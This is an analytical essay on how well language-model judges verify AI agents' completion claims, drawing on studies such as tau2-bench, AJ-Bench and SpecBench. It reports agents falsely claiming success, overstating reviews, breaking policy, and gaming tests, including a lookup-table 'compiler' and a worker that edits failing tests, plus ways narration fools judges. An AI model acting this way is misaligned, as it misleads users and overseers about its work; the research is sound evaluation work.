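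The best argument for OpenHands' design is that a worker can misunderstand a requirement, build the wrong thing and then audit it against the same misunderstanding. A separate judge at least reads the requirement afresh. The Anthropic engineer's experience of agents overrating their own work supports this, although those agents were building whole applications, which are easier to grade too generously than a count of failed tests. Claude Code's judge also reads the condition afresh, but its main advantage is that it uses a small model, which costs little to run.

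When one command can show whether the task is done, as with the login tests, a command check makes both designs unnecessary. Harder cases need both inspection and judgement, such as deciding whether a migrated application still behaves as its design document requires. The worker's access and a second reader are both most useful in these cases.

The two approaches can be combined without giving the judge any tools. If Codex runs commands to check each requirement, the transcript will include those commands and their output, and a separate model could review them before the loop ends. That judge would still depend on which checks Codex chose to run, but it could detect that Codex hadn't checked a requirement.

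Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Completion evaluator* describes another combination, in a plugin for Claude Code. Before marking a goal complete, the worker has to start a subagent, pass it the objective and the evidence, and wait for its verdict. The subagent starts with a fresh context and can read the stored objective and run tools. But the plugin relies on a prompt to make the worker start the subagent, so a worker that ignores the prompt skips the check. A hook that started the evaluator automatically at the end of each turn would remove that weakness.

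## False success in tau2-bench and AppWorld: can a judge tell a true claim of completion from a false one?

The completion checks in these products seem to have no published error rates. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks, where a program checks the system's final state and researchers can compare a judge's verdict with the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two benchmarks to study false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise.

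### How often agents claim success falsely

In tau2-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to read and change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state with the expected one and marks the run a success or failure. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found 1,730 failures.

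A program then classified each failed run by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" counted as an admission that the task was unfinished. The program labeled a run a false success if the message contained a claim but no admission, an honest failure if it contained an admission but no claim, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

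| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns give shares of the failures. In absolute terms there were 616 false successes, or about 6% of all runs.

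In telecom, the simulated customer can both talk to the agent and check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but warns that telecom is the only such domain and has just 15 cases. The set phrases could also fit telecom conversations less well than conversations about refunds and bookings, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the telecom share would reach only 21% even if every ambiguous run were a false success.

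The share varied just as widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the false successes it tended to argue that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

In a manual check of 200 failures, human labels matched the phrase search in 91.5% of cases. The labels recorded how the agent had closed the conversation, so they support the distinction between claims and admissions but don't establish that the claimed action never happened. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids, and the agent cancels the reservation anyway. The benchmark marks the run as a failure because the reservation should still exist. If the agent then reports the cancellation,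 its statement is true, but Advani's method would count it as a false success.

This probably affects the airline figures much more than the retail ones. In Im's own runs, agents without extra safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. A transcript judge can catch an invented refund by noticing that no tool call issued one, but it has to know the policy to see that a real cancellation violated it.

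In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music, agents can write "success" or "fail" to a database field when they stop, so Advani didn't need to interpret their language. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", and Advani excluded them. The other two reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (76%) they reported success. They reported success 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. These two designs used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current agents may do much better on the same tasks.

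Newer agents still overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. A transcript judge should be able to catch many of these reports, because the transcript shows which files the agent opened.

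Other false reports are harder to catch. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 69.3% of the agents' unfaithful claims overstated task success. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, in the contributor's copy of the project, so the changes never reached the pull request. The test output was genuine, so to reject the claim, a judge would have to notice which branch the pull request used.

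### Five judges and six prompts

Advani asked five language models to judge about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. Each model gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence from 0 to 1. Advani combined these into a suspicion score, in which "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1 and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half:

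AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ P(s_false = s_true).

A judge that always ranks the false success higher has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 ranks the pair in the wrong order more often than not. AUROC measures how well a judge separates the two groups, not the share of verdicts it gets right. It doesn't depend on where a developer sets the threshold for rejecting a run, or on how common false success is.

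The basic prompt showed the judge the full transcript and asked whether the agent had completed the task. One variation removed the agent's closing message, and another removed everything the agent had written, leaving the user's requests and the tool calls with their results. Two more kept the full transcript but told the judge to work through a checklist or to go through the conversation turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the full transcript with the benchmark's task specification, which includes the actions the agent should have taken.

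| Judge | Full transcript | No closing message | Tools and user only | Checklist | Turn by turn | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 | – |
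| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 | – |

The best score, 0.640, means that Sonnet ranked the false success as more suspicious in about 64 of every 100 pairs. With roughly 100 runs in each group, the 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.72 by a standard approximation. This score is the highest of 28, so part of its lead is probably luck. Most of the other scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

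Advani concludes from the last column that judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it", because Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 in its best condition without it. But that best condition left out the closing message, while the specification was given with the full transcript. Adding the specification to the full transcript raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, but barely changed Llama's. The specification may therefore have helped a little, though none of the three judges came close to being reliable.

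This is still a poor result, because a judge with the list of expected actions could compare it with the tool calls in the transcript. It suggests that the judges made many of the errors despite having the evidence they needed, though missing evidence could explain some of them. For the text classifier described below, Advani cut tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300, and the paper doesn't specify whether the judges read the same shortened text. If they did, the cuts may have removed some of the details that separated a correct change from an incorrect one.

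### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained a much simpler detector on labelled runs. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in fewer runs, and uses a set of decision trees to turn the weighted counts into a score. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

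According to Advani, if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge would find 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to review, not to decide their outcome.

However, the two percentages come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. The reported figures imply about 7% in the classifier's set and 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of them, so the judge could not have come close to the classifier's 72%. A fairer comparison applies the judge's error rates to a set with 7% false successes. At the same flag rate, the judge would then find roughly 16% of them, still far fewer than the classifier, and only about one in nine flagged runs would be a false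 success.

Some of that lead could come from how the phrase search created the labels. Every false success contains a claim phrase by definition, but a successful run may end with a simple goodbye, so a classifier could do well by detecting the phrases. Advani tested this by hiding the 30 most useful words and word pairs, which reduced AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924. Phrase detection therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lead. But the 0.940 comes from a random split, in which runs of the same task appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have learned to recognise difficult tasks.

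Other shortcuts are possible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that much of the reported performance of failure detectors comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer.

The classifier also transfers poorly between domains. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC fell to 0.67. A simpler linear version scored 0.70, which rose to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A team with many similar runs could collect those examples, but someone who gives a coding agent a new completion condition each day could not. The classifier also doesn't take the completion condition as input, so it can't identify what is missing for the worker.

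### Comparisons that contain only failed runs

Advani argues that the judges score poorly because they treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Much of the support for this comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Every judge tended to rate the honest failures as more suspicious, with AUROC scores of 0.18 to 0.30 across all the prompts tested. Advani describes the judges as "anti-correlated with truth" on this comparison.

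But every run in the comparison failed, so the correct answer to whether the agent had completed the task was always no. A judge that answered no with the same confidence each time would always be right, yet it would score 0.5. A judge that was 95% confident that each false success had failed and 99% confident that each honest failure had failed would also always be right, yet it would score 0. The low scores therefore show that judges were less confident in rejecting false successes than honest failures, but not that they accepted the false successes.

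The AppWorld test has the same problem. It used 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, and the judges again had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The best score was 0.537, from GPT-4o. Sonnet's score fell from 0.368 to 0.289 when Advani added the task description, and to 0.274 with a further hint that tasks requiring a change can't succeed through read requests alone. Sonnet could have produced those scores while correctly rejecting all 200 runs, so the drop doesn't establish Advani's conclusion that the failure gets worse with more context. Advani doesn't report how many runs each judge marked as completed, which would settle the question.

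The classifier's score of 0.95 on AppWorld doesn't change this. Advani trained it to distinguish false successes from honest failures, but never asked the judges to do that. The judges also saw only a list of requests, such as one to read a shopping cart, without the data returned. A /goal judge normally sees much more evidence.

The comparison with true successes avoids the problem because the correct answer differs between the two groups. It supports the claim that these five judges did badly, but only for customer-service conversations.

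### How much does confident language explain?

If confident closing messages mislead judges, removing them should help. Removing them raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but the average rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, the average was 0.54. A closing message can also contain useful clues, and losing those would hide some of the benefit of removing it. Even so, confident language seems to explain only a small part of the errors.

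The comparison with honest failures supports the same conclusion. Even when judges couldn't see the closing message, they found those runs more suspicious, so something else in the transcript must have contributed. One possibility is that honest failures more often include a tool error or a transfer to a human.

A more direct test rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs, so a false claim alone can change a verdict, but in this small sample it usually didn't. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents. These judges wrongly accepted more runs when only the agent's narration changed, and warning them reduced the effect without removing it.

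Ordinary final messages from coding agents seem to do less harm. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three judges to assess code changes from 21 agents on 100 software issues, with and without the agent's final message. Adding the message changed the rate of false accepts by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points, and the intervals ruled out average increases of more than about 3.5 points. The judges could read the code itself, so the agent's description may have mattered less. Li also used the messages as the agents wrote them, so the result doesn't contradict evidence that deliberate changes can mislead a judge.

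A judge may also fail to compare the final message with the steps before it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Some faults left the agent's reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. When told to check each step, a model with 14 billion parameters caught all 200 of these and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it caught only 18% of the faults that were invented promises in the reply. The model is far smaller than the leading judges, and the support desk follows a script, but the experiment shows that a judge can examine an agent's actions carefully and still miss a sentence that nothing in the transcript supports.

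### Newer judges on similar tasks

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025. Li tested newer ones on the original tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, using 1,240 conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge received the company's policy and the full conversation, including tool results. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations and rejected 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol was far stricter, accepting 7% of the failures but rejecting 79% of the successes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best balance, accepting 25% of the failures and rejecting 28% of the successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 34% of the failures and rejected 42% of the successes.

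It's possible to put these results on roughly the same scale as Advani's. If a judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, its AUROC is

1 − (false-accept rate + false-reject rate) / 2.

This gives about 0.74 for Opus 5.5, 0.62 for GPT-5 mini and Gemini, and 0.57 for GPT-6 Sol. Opus clearly beats Advani's best score, although its task was probably easier because Li's failures included cases where the agent admitted failure. The other three scored no higher than Sonnet 4.5 did.

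A rule in the tau-bench policy partly explains GPT-6 Sol's strictness. Agents must not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but the benchmark doesn't apply this rule when scoring a run. In nearly a third of the cases where GPT-6 Sol rejected a successful conversation by Claude, it cited the rule as a reason. The judge may have applied the policy correctly in those cases. The problem is with the test condition rather than the judge's reading, because the criteria in the prompt differed from those the benchmark scores.

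Im's experiment on tau2-bench suggests that giving a judge the policy can lead it to reject correct runs. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a forbidden change. The main judge accepted at least 10 of them, even with the policy or the full transcript. A stronger judge accepted 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs. A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, by checking whether the agent had changed anything when it shouldn't have. But the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a judge of a real task doesn't have.

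Im also found that the main judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a run twice, but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. This supports the earlier point that a judge's errors are likely to repeat from turn to turn.

The evidence and the question given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of model. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared two ways of judging about 3,700 tau2-bench conversations. A judge that saw the goal and the tool calls, and rated how well the agent had resolved the task and followed policy, reached an AUROC of 0.73. When it saw only the conversation and rated how the customer would feel, it scored 0.49. A human panel's satisfaction ratings also did poorly, scoring 0.44 on a sample of 150 conversations, and 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying had failed. The experiment changed both the evidence and the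 question, so it can't show which made the difference.

Judges do much better on some other tasks. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a model from Anthropic's Opus series reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on 292 runs by web agents. Human experts had labeled each run a success or failure by reviewing the run itself, so the judge could usually see the evidence for the label too. In tau2-bench, the label depends on an expected final state that the judge doesn't normally see. Advani's limit of 0.65 therefore applies to particular models and tasks, not to language-model judges in general.

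Coding agents fall between these cases. Even recent judges make many mistakes when they have no test output. Li showed three judges the code changes that 35 agents had written for real software issues. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the changes that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The judges may have had good reason to accept some of these changes. Another model, which could see the maintainers' solution, disagreed with the test result on 23% of the failed changes that most of the judges had accepted.

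The judges were also more likely to accept failed work from the more capable agents, even when Li compared failures on the same issues. This is a correlation among published agents, and their failures may differ in ways that make some harder to spot. Still, a team can't assume that a judge's false-accept rate on one agent will stay the same when it upgrades the agent.

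## AJ-Bench: what a judge gains by inspecting the system itself

In tau2-bench, the correct verdict depends on the final state of a database that the judge usually can't open. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge improves when it can inspect the result, by giving language models the same recorded runs with and without tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls a judge that gathers evidence this way "agentic" and one that relies on the material it receives, as a transcript judge does, "fixed-context".

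### Rebuilding the final state

AJ-Bench contains 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. In the search tasks, an agent answers a research question and links to its sources. In the data tasks, it reorganises files or changes records in a Postgres database. In the graphical tasks, it edits a PowerPoint, Word or Excel document with a mouse and keyboard.

For the data and graphical tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed each run's actions to restore the final state. The judge could then list the files in a folder, query a table or click on a slide. For search tasks, it could open web pages, including those the agent had cited. It judged search answers one item at a time, such as one film in a list of three, and judged the other runs as a whole.

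People assigned most of the labels or checked the ones that scripts had assigned. In wide search, where the agent collects many facts into a table, six language models decided the label by majority vote. A judge could score well on those 27 runs by making the same mistakes as those models.

Shi and colleagues also removed tasks that were subjective, depended on fast-changing information such as prices, or had an unstable final state. The results therefore apply best to tasks with a definite outcome that a judge can observe.

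### F1 scores with and without tools

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 reaches 100% only if the judge accepts every successful run and no others. It doesn't count correct rejections, so a judge that accepts every run can still score fairly well. If half the runs succeeded, that judge would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%.

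The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, over three trials.

| Category | Runs | GPT-5-mini, no tools | With tools | Gain | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 5.1 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 8.8 |
| Deep search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 7.3 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 19.2 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 7.1 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 12.3 |
| Postgres | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 1.8 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 6.4 |
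| PowerPoint | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 31.2 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 24.8 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 8.9 |
| Excel | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 17.5 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 9.6 |
| Average | 516 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 13.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

Both models improved in every category. But the average weights the seven categories equally, so the three office programs make up three-sevenths of the score, though they provide only a fifth of the runs. Weighting the categories by number of runs would lower GPT-5-mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raise DeepSeek's to about 13.7.

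The published error rates also imply that a judge that accepted everything would average an F1 of about 67%. Both models scored below that without tools, but they were still more useful because they caught some failures, which that judge never would. In a completion loop, one false accept ends the run, so the separate error rates matter more than F1.

| Category | GPT-5-mini: false accepts | GPT-5-mini: false rejects | DeepSeek: false accepts | DeepSeek: false rejects |
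|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 40% → 18% | 37% → 41% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Deep search | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 42% → 38% | 34% → 25% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Postgres | 46% → 35% | 26% → 29% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| PowerPoint | 14% → 16% | 67% → 29% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Word | 39% → 28% | 56% → 28% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 37% → 9% | 35% → 25% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

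The arrows run from the rate without tools to the rate with them. False accepts are a share of failed runs or items, and false rejects are a share of successful ones. (The paper's recall figures for DeepSeek on Postgres contradict its false-reject rates, but the F1 scores agree with the false-reject rates, so the table uses those.)

Much of the improvement came from fewer false rejects. On the file tasks, DeepSeek's F1 rose by 12 points even though it still accepted about half of the failed runs. On PowerPoint, neither model became better at catching failures. On Excel, GPT-5-mini's false accepts, the errors that matter most in a completion loop, fell from 37% to 9%. But even with tools, DeepSeek accepted 57% of failed Postgres runs. At that rate, a loop would more often than not stop the first time the worker presented unfinished work.

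### Do tools help most where the transcript shows least?

GPT-5-mini's gains suggest that they do. In one PowerPoint task, the user asks the agent to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The transcript lists three clicks and a drag between two screen positions, but doesn't show the slide. With tools, the judge can read the interface's accessibility tree, a text description of the items on screen and their positions. It found that the picture had moved from the left of the slide to the right. In the file tasks, a call that writes a file normally includes the new text, so the judge can check much of the result without opening the file.

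DeepSeek fits this pattern only partly. Its largest gain was also on PowerPoint, but it gained more on the file tasks than on Word or Excel. The Word result is very uncertain, because it is based on only 24 runs and the 95% interval for DeepSeek's score without tools is 45 to 95.

Search transcripts also leave out a lot, so DeepSeek's gain of 19 points on deep search may not be another exception. The transcripts include the agent's answer and its links, but not necessarily the text of the linked pages. Shi and colleagues told the judges to reject any claim they couldn't verify, which probably explains why DeepSeek rejected nearly half of the correct items when it couldn't open the pages. With tools, it rejected far fewer correct items but accepted more incorrect ones.

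Tests of four more models support the pattern more clearly. Averaged over Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, tools raised F1 by about 16 points on PowerPoint, 6 on wide search and less than 1 on files. Much of the PowerPoint gain came from GLM-4.7, which rose from 40 to 80. Access to the files doesn't guarantee a better verdict, since Sonnet 4.5's F1 on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7 with tools.

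The prompts may also explain some of the PowerPoint gain. For graphical tasks, the judge with tools was told to gather evidence at least twice and to focus on the result instead of the method, while the judge without tools received shorter, more general instructions. A judge that focuses on the result should reject fewer successful runs that used an unexpected method, and the improvement on PowerPoint came entirely from fewer false rejects. Giving both judges matching instructions would show how much of the gain came from the tools.

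Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.1 on PowerPoint without tools, almost the same as GPT-5-mini with them, so the transcripts contained more useful evidence than GPT-5-mini used without tools. Tools helped GPT-5-mini partly by supplying missing facts, and perhaps also by making the available facts easier to interpret.

### Small judges with tools and large judges without them

Shi and colleagues claim that their judge with tools "consistently outperforms" the best judges without them. Their main results don't support this for both of the models they tested with tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75.0, below DeepSeek with tools (77.3) but above GPT-5-mini with tools (72.4). Gemini also beat both tool-using judges on wide search, files and Postgres. DeepSeek's higher average came mainly from the office programs.

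AJ-Bench better supports a narrower claim, that tools can make a small model competitive with a much stronger one. GPT-5-mini with tools beat the larger GPT-5 without them by 11 points. Claude Code's /goal uses a small model as its judge. If AJ-Bench's results carry over, giving that model tools could help about as much as replacing it with a larger one, though AJ-Bench includes little that resembles a long coding session.

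More reasoning before the verdict had a less consistent effect. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Its medium score was only about one point above Gemini 3 Pro's. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it.

DeepSeek's F1 as a judge rose in every category tested when it was allowed more turns to inspect the system, most steeply when the turn limit was low. The gains were largest in Word and PowerPoint, perhaps because the judge has to look through several menus or slides to find the relevant detail.

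A judge's score also depends on the program that runs it. Shi and colleagues repeated some tests with ReAct, a framework in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. In these tests, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1 on wide search with tools, almost 10 points below its score without them.

### Agent-based hooks and the claude-goal plugin

Claude Code users can choose between these kinds of judge. Besides the prompt-based hook behind /goal, they can use the experimental kind mentioned earlier, called an agent-based hook. It starts a subagent with the user's prompt and data about the event that triggered the hook. The subagent can investigate for up to 50 turns before it approves or returns a reason for refusing. When the hook runs at the end of a turn, a refusal has the same effect as "not yet met" in /goal.

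Anthropic recommends prompt-based hooks when the input contains enough information to decide, and agent-based hooks when the judge has to check the code itself. Agent-based hooks time out after 60 seconds by default, compared with 30 for prompt-based hooks, so a user with a slow test suite would need to raise the limit. Agent-based hooks also can't return "impossible", so a task that can't be completed needs another way to end.

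The judge's tools determine which claims it can check. Anthropic's reference gives as examples Read, Grep and Glob, which open and search files. With only these, a judge could confirm that all forty login tests exist and look for weakened ones. It would have to predict whether they pass unless it also had a tool that runs commands.

The evaluator subagent described earlier is part of claude-goal, a plugin from Nuko Nova Dynamics, and can use a shell. It returns "complete", "incomplete" or "unverifiable" with a reason, and the worker acts on the verdict. Its instructions are to require concrete evidence, such as a passing test or an exit code, and to treat a vague claim as incomplete.

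"Unverifiable" is a useful addition because a judge with only two verdicts has to report missing evidence as either success or failure. For example, if the login tests need a password that the evaluator doesn't have, the correct verdict is "unverifiable".

But the plugin then lets the worker audit itself and mark the goal complete, so the worker's own judgment decides the cases that the evaluator couldn't check. Nuko Nova Dynamics calls this a safety net against false rejects, but it also allows false accepts. Nuko Nova Dynamics claims, without giving measurements, that the evaluator makes false accepts rare, but that claim can't cover goals completed this way. The plugin records whether the evaluator or the worker marked the goal complete, so a user can find these cases afterwards. Returning an unverifiable goal to the user would be safer when an unfinished result could do harm.

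The evaluator has no editing tool, but unless its shell is restricted, it can still change files with ordinary commands, although Nuko Nova Dynamics says it can't modify the code. Even a test run may alter a database. The testing tool described in agent-exam's *Writing judges* has a safer setup. It gives its file-inspecting judge read-only access to a copy of the worker's folder, which preserves the original if the judge makes a mistake.

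### What a judge with tools still gets wrong

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's remaining errors by cause. On the file tasks, about 56% came from misreading a tool's output, 37% from reasoning wrongly about correct evidence, and about 7% from skipping a necessary tool or using the wrong one. The split varied between categories, but misreading and faulty reasoning caused most of the errors in every category.

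These figures may understate how often a judge looks in the wrong place. In one run, the worker had to fix a neural network's code, where a layer had the wrong input size, but it changed an unrelated line instead. The judge opened the whole file but spent most of its effort analysing the worker's edit and never checked the faulty layer. Shi and colleagues class this as a misread tool output, but the judge also looked in the wrong place because it followed the worker's edit.

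In another run, the user asked for all files with duplicate content to go into a separate folder. The worker left one copy of each file in place. The judge found every duplicate and considered the correct interpretation, but accepted the worker's reading as "defensible and consistent". More access wouldn't have helped, because the judge already had the facts and the disagreement was about what the task meant.

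A third judge correctly found that a required file was missing and reasoned that the run had failed, yet the system recorded a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program extracted the wrong verdict. OpenHands treats an unreadable reply as incomplete, but that rule would help only if the program detected that the reply was unreadable.

Inspection can also mislead a judge if the worker has changed what the judge inspects. Suppose the worker on the login page edits a failing test so that it always passes. A judge that runs all forty tests gets a current, complete and genuine report of forty passes. It can detect the change by comparing the tests with an earlier version, but it has to come up with that check itself. The transcript may show the edit, so a judge with tools should normally read it too.

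A judge that inspects a system can also change it by mistake. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge uses a second model, the probe, to gather evidence in the live application. The probe is instructed not to complete or repair the task, but each probe starts from the state the previous one left, so an accidental click could still affect later checks. AJ-Bench's graphical judges worked on replayed copies, so their mistakes couldn't damage a user's work.

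A program that can read the exact state of a system may judge it more accurately than a model that inspects it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hard-coded checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. The judge could miss small visual differences, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. But someone has to write a check for each task, which is practical for a benchmark and often too much work for a single request.

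Every inspection also takes time and money. Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools on the full benchmark because of the expense. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives figures for judges that looked for harm caused by computer-use agents. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and access to both the transcript and the system, a verdict took an average of 15 calls, 59 seconds and $0.27. That is far more than one reply from a small model costs, though completion checks may cost more or less than these harm checks.

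Giving the judge the transcript as well can reduce the number of calls it makes, but perhaps also make it less thorough. Setia and colleagues found that a DeepSeek judge made 24 calls per run when it could only inspect the system and 13 when it also had the transcript. With the transcript, it also missed more harm. This may not hold for completion checks, but developers shouldn't assume that a judge will use its tools fully when it has a plausible transcript.

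Calling the judge less often also saves money. An agent-based Stop hook investigates every time the worker stops, even when the worker's summary lists unfinished work. In claude-goal, the worker calls the evaluator only when it concludes that the goal is complete. A Claude Code user could get a similar saving without relying on the worker to request the check. A transcript judge would first reject the runs that are obviously unfinished, and a judge with tools would examine only the rest.

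## SpecBench: real test results that do not show the task was done

A judge with tools can rerun the tests, but a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. The verdict "met" then misleads the user, even though the test output is genuine and the judge read it correctly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when coding agents build whole programs.

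### Visible tests and held-out tests

SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads JSON files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code and visible tests that it can run while it works. A second set of tests, the held-out tests, is hidden from the agent.

A visible test checks one feature, and a held-out test combines several. In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may need all three in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program for each task passes both sets. They measure the difference between the two scores:

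gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

SpecBench tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with six other models, in about 2,000 runs overall. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. One of the three outer programs kept refining a single version, much as a completion loop does.

Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points with each of the three outer programs. Gaps tended to grow with the length of the reference program, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap on any one project poorly. On tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program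 passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

More attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The growth was clearer in an earlier experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible measure was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model that used it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that had improved on the visible measure was 26 percentage points higher than the share that had improved on the hidden one. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. A loop that runs until the visible measure is good enough could therefore make that measure less informative over time.

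### A compiler that memorised its tests

In the most extreme example, Codex was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it wrote looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the saved result. It couldn't handle any program that wasn't in the table.

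Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler. The outer program kept the lookup table instead because the table passed more visible tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

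If the completion condition were that all visible tests pass, a judge should reject this lookup table because it passes only 97% of them. But Zhao and colleagues report gaps of up to 99 points for lookup tables on the same task. With 46 visible tests, a gap that large is possible only if the program passes every one. A judge would then be correct to answer "met", even though the program doesn't work as a compiler.

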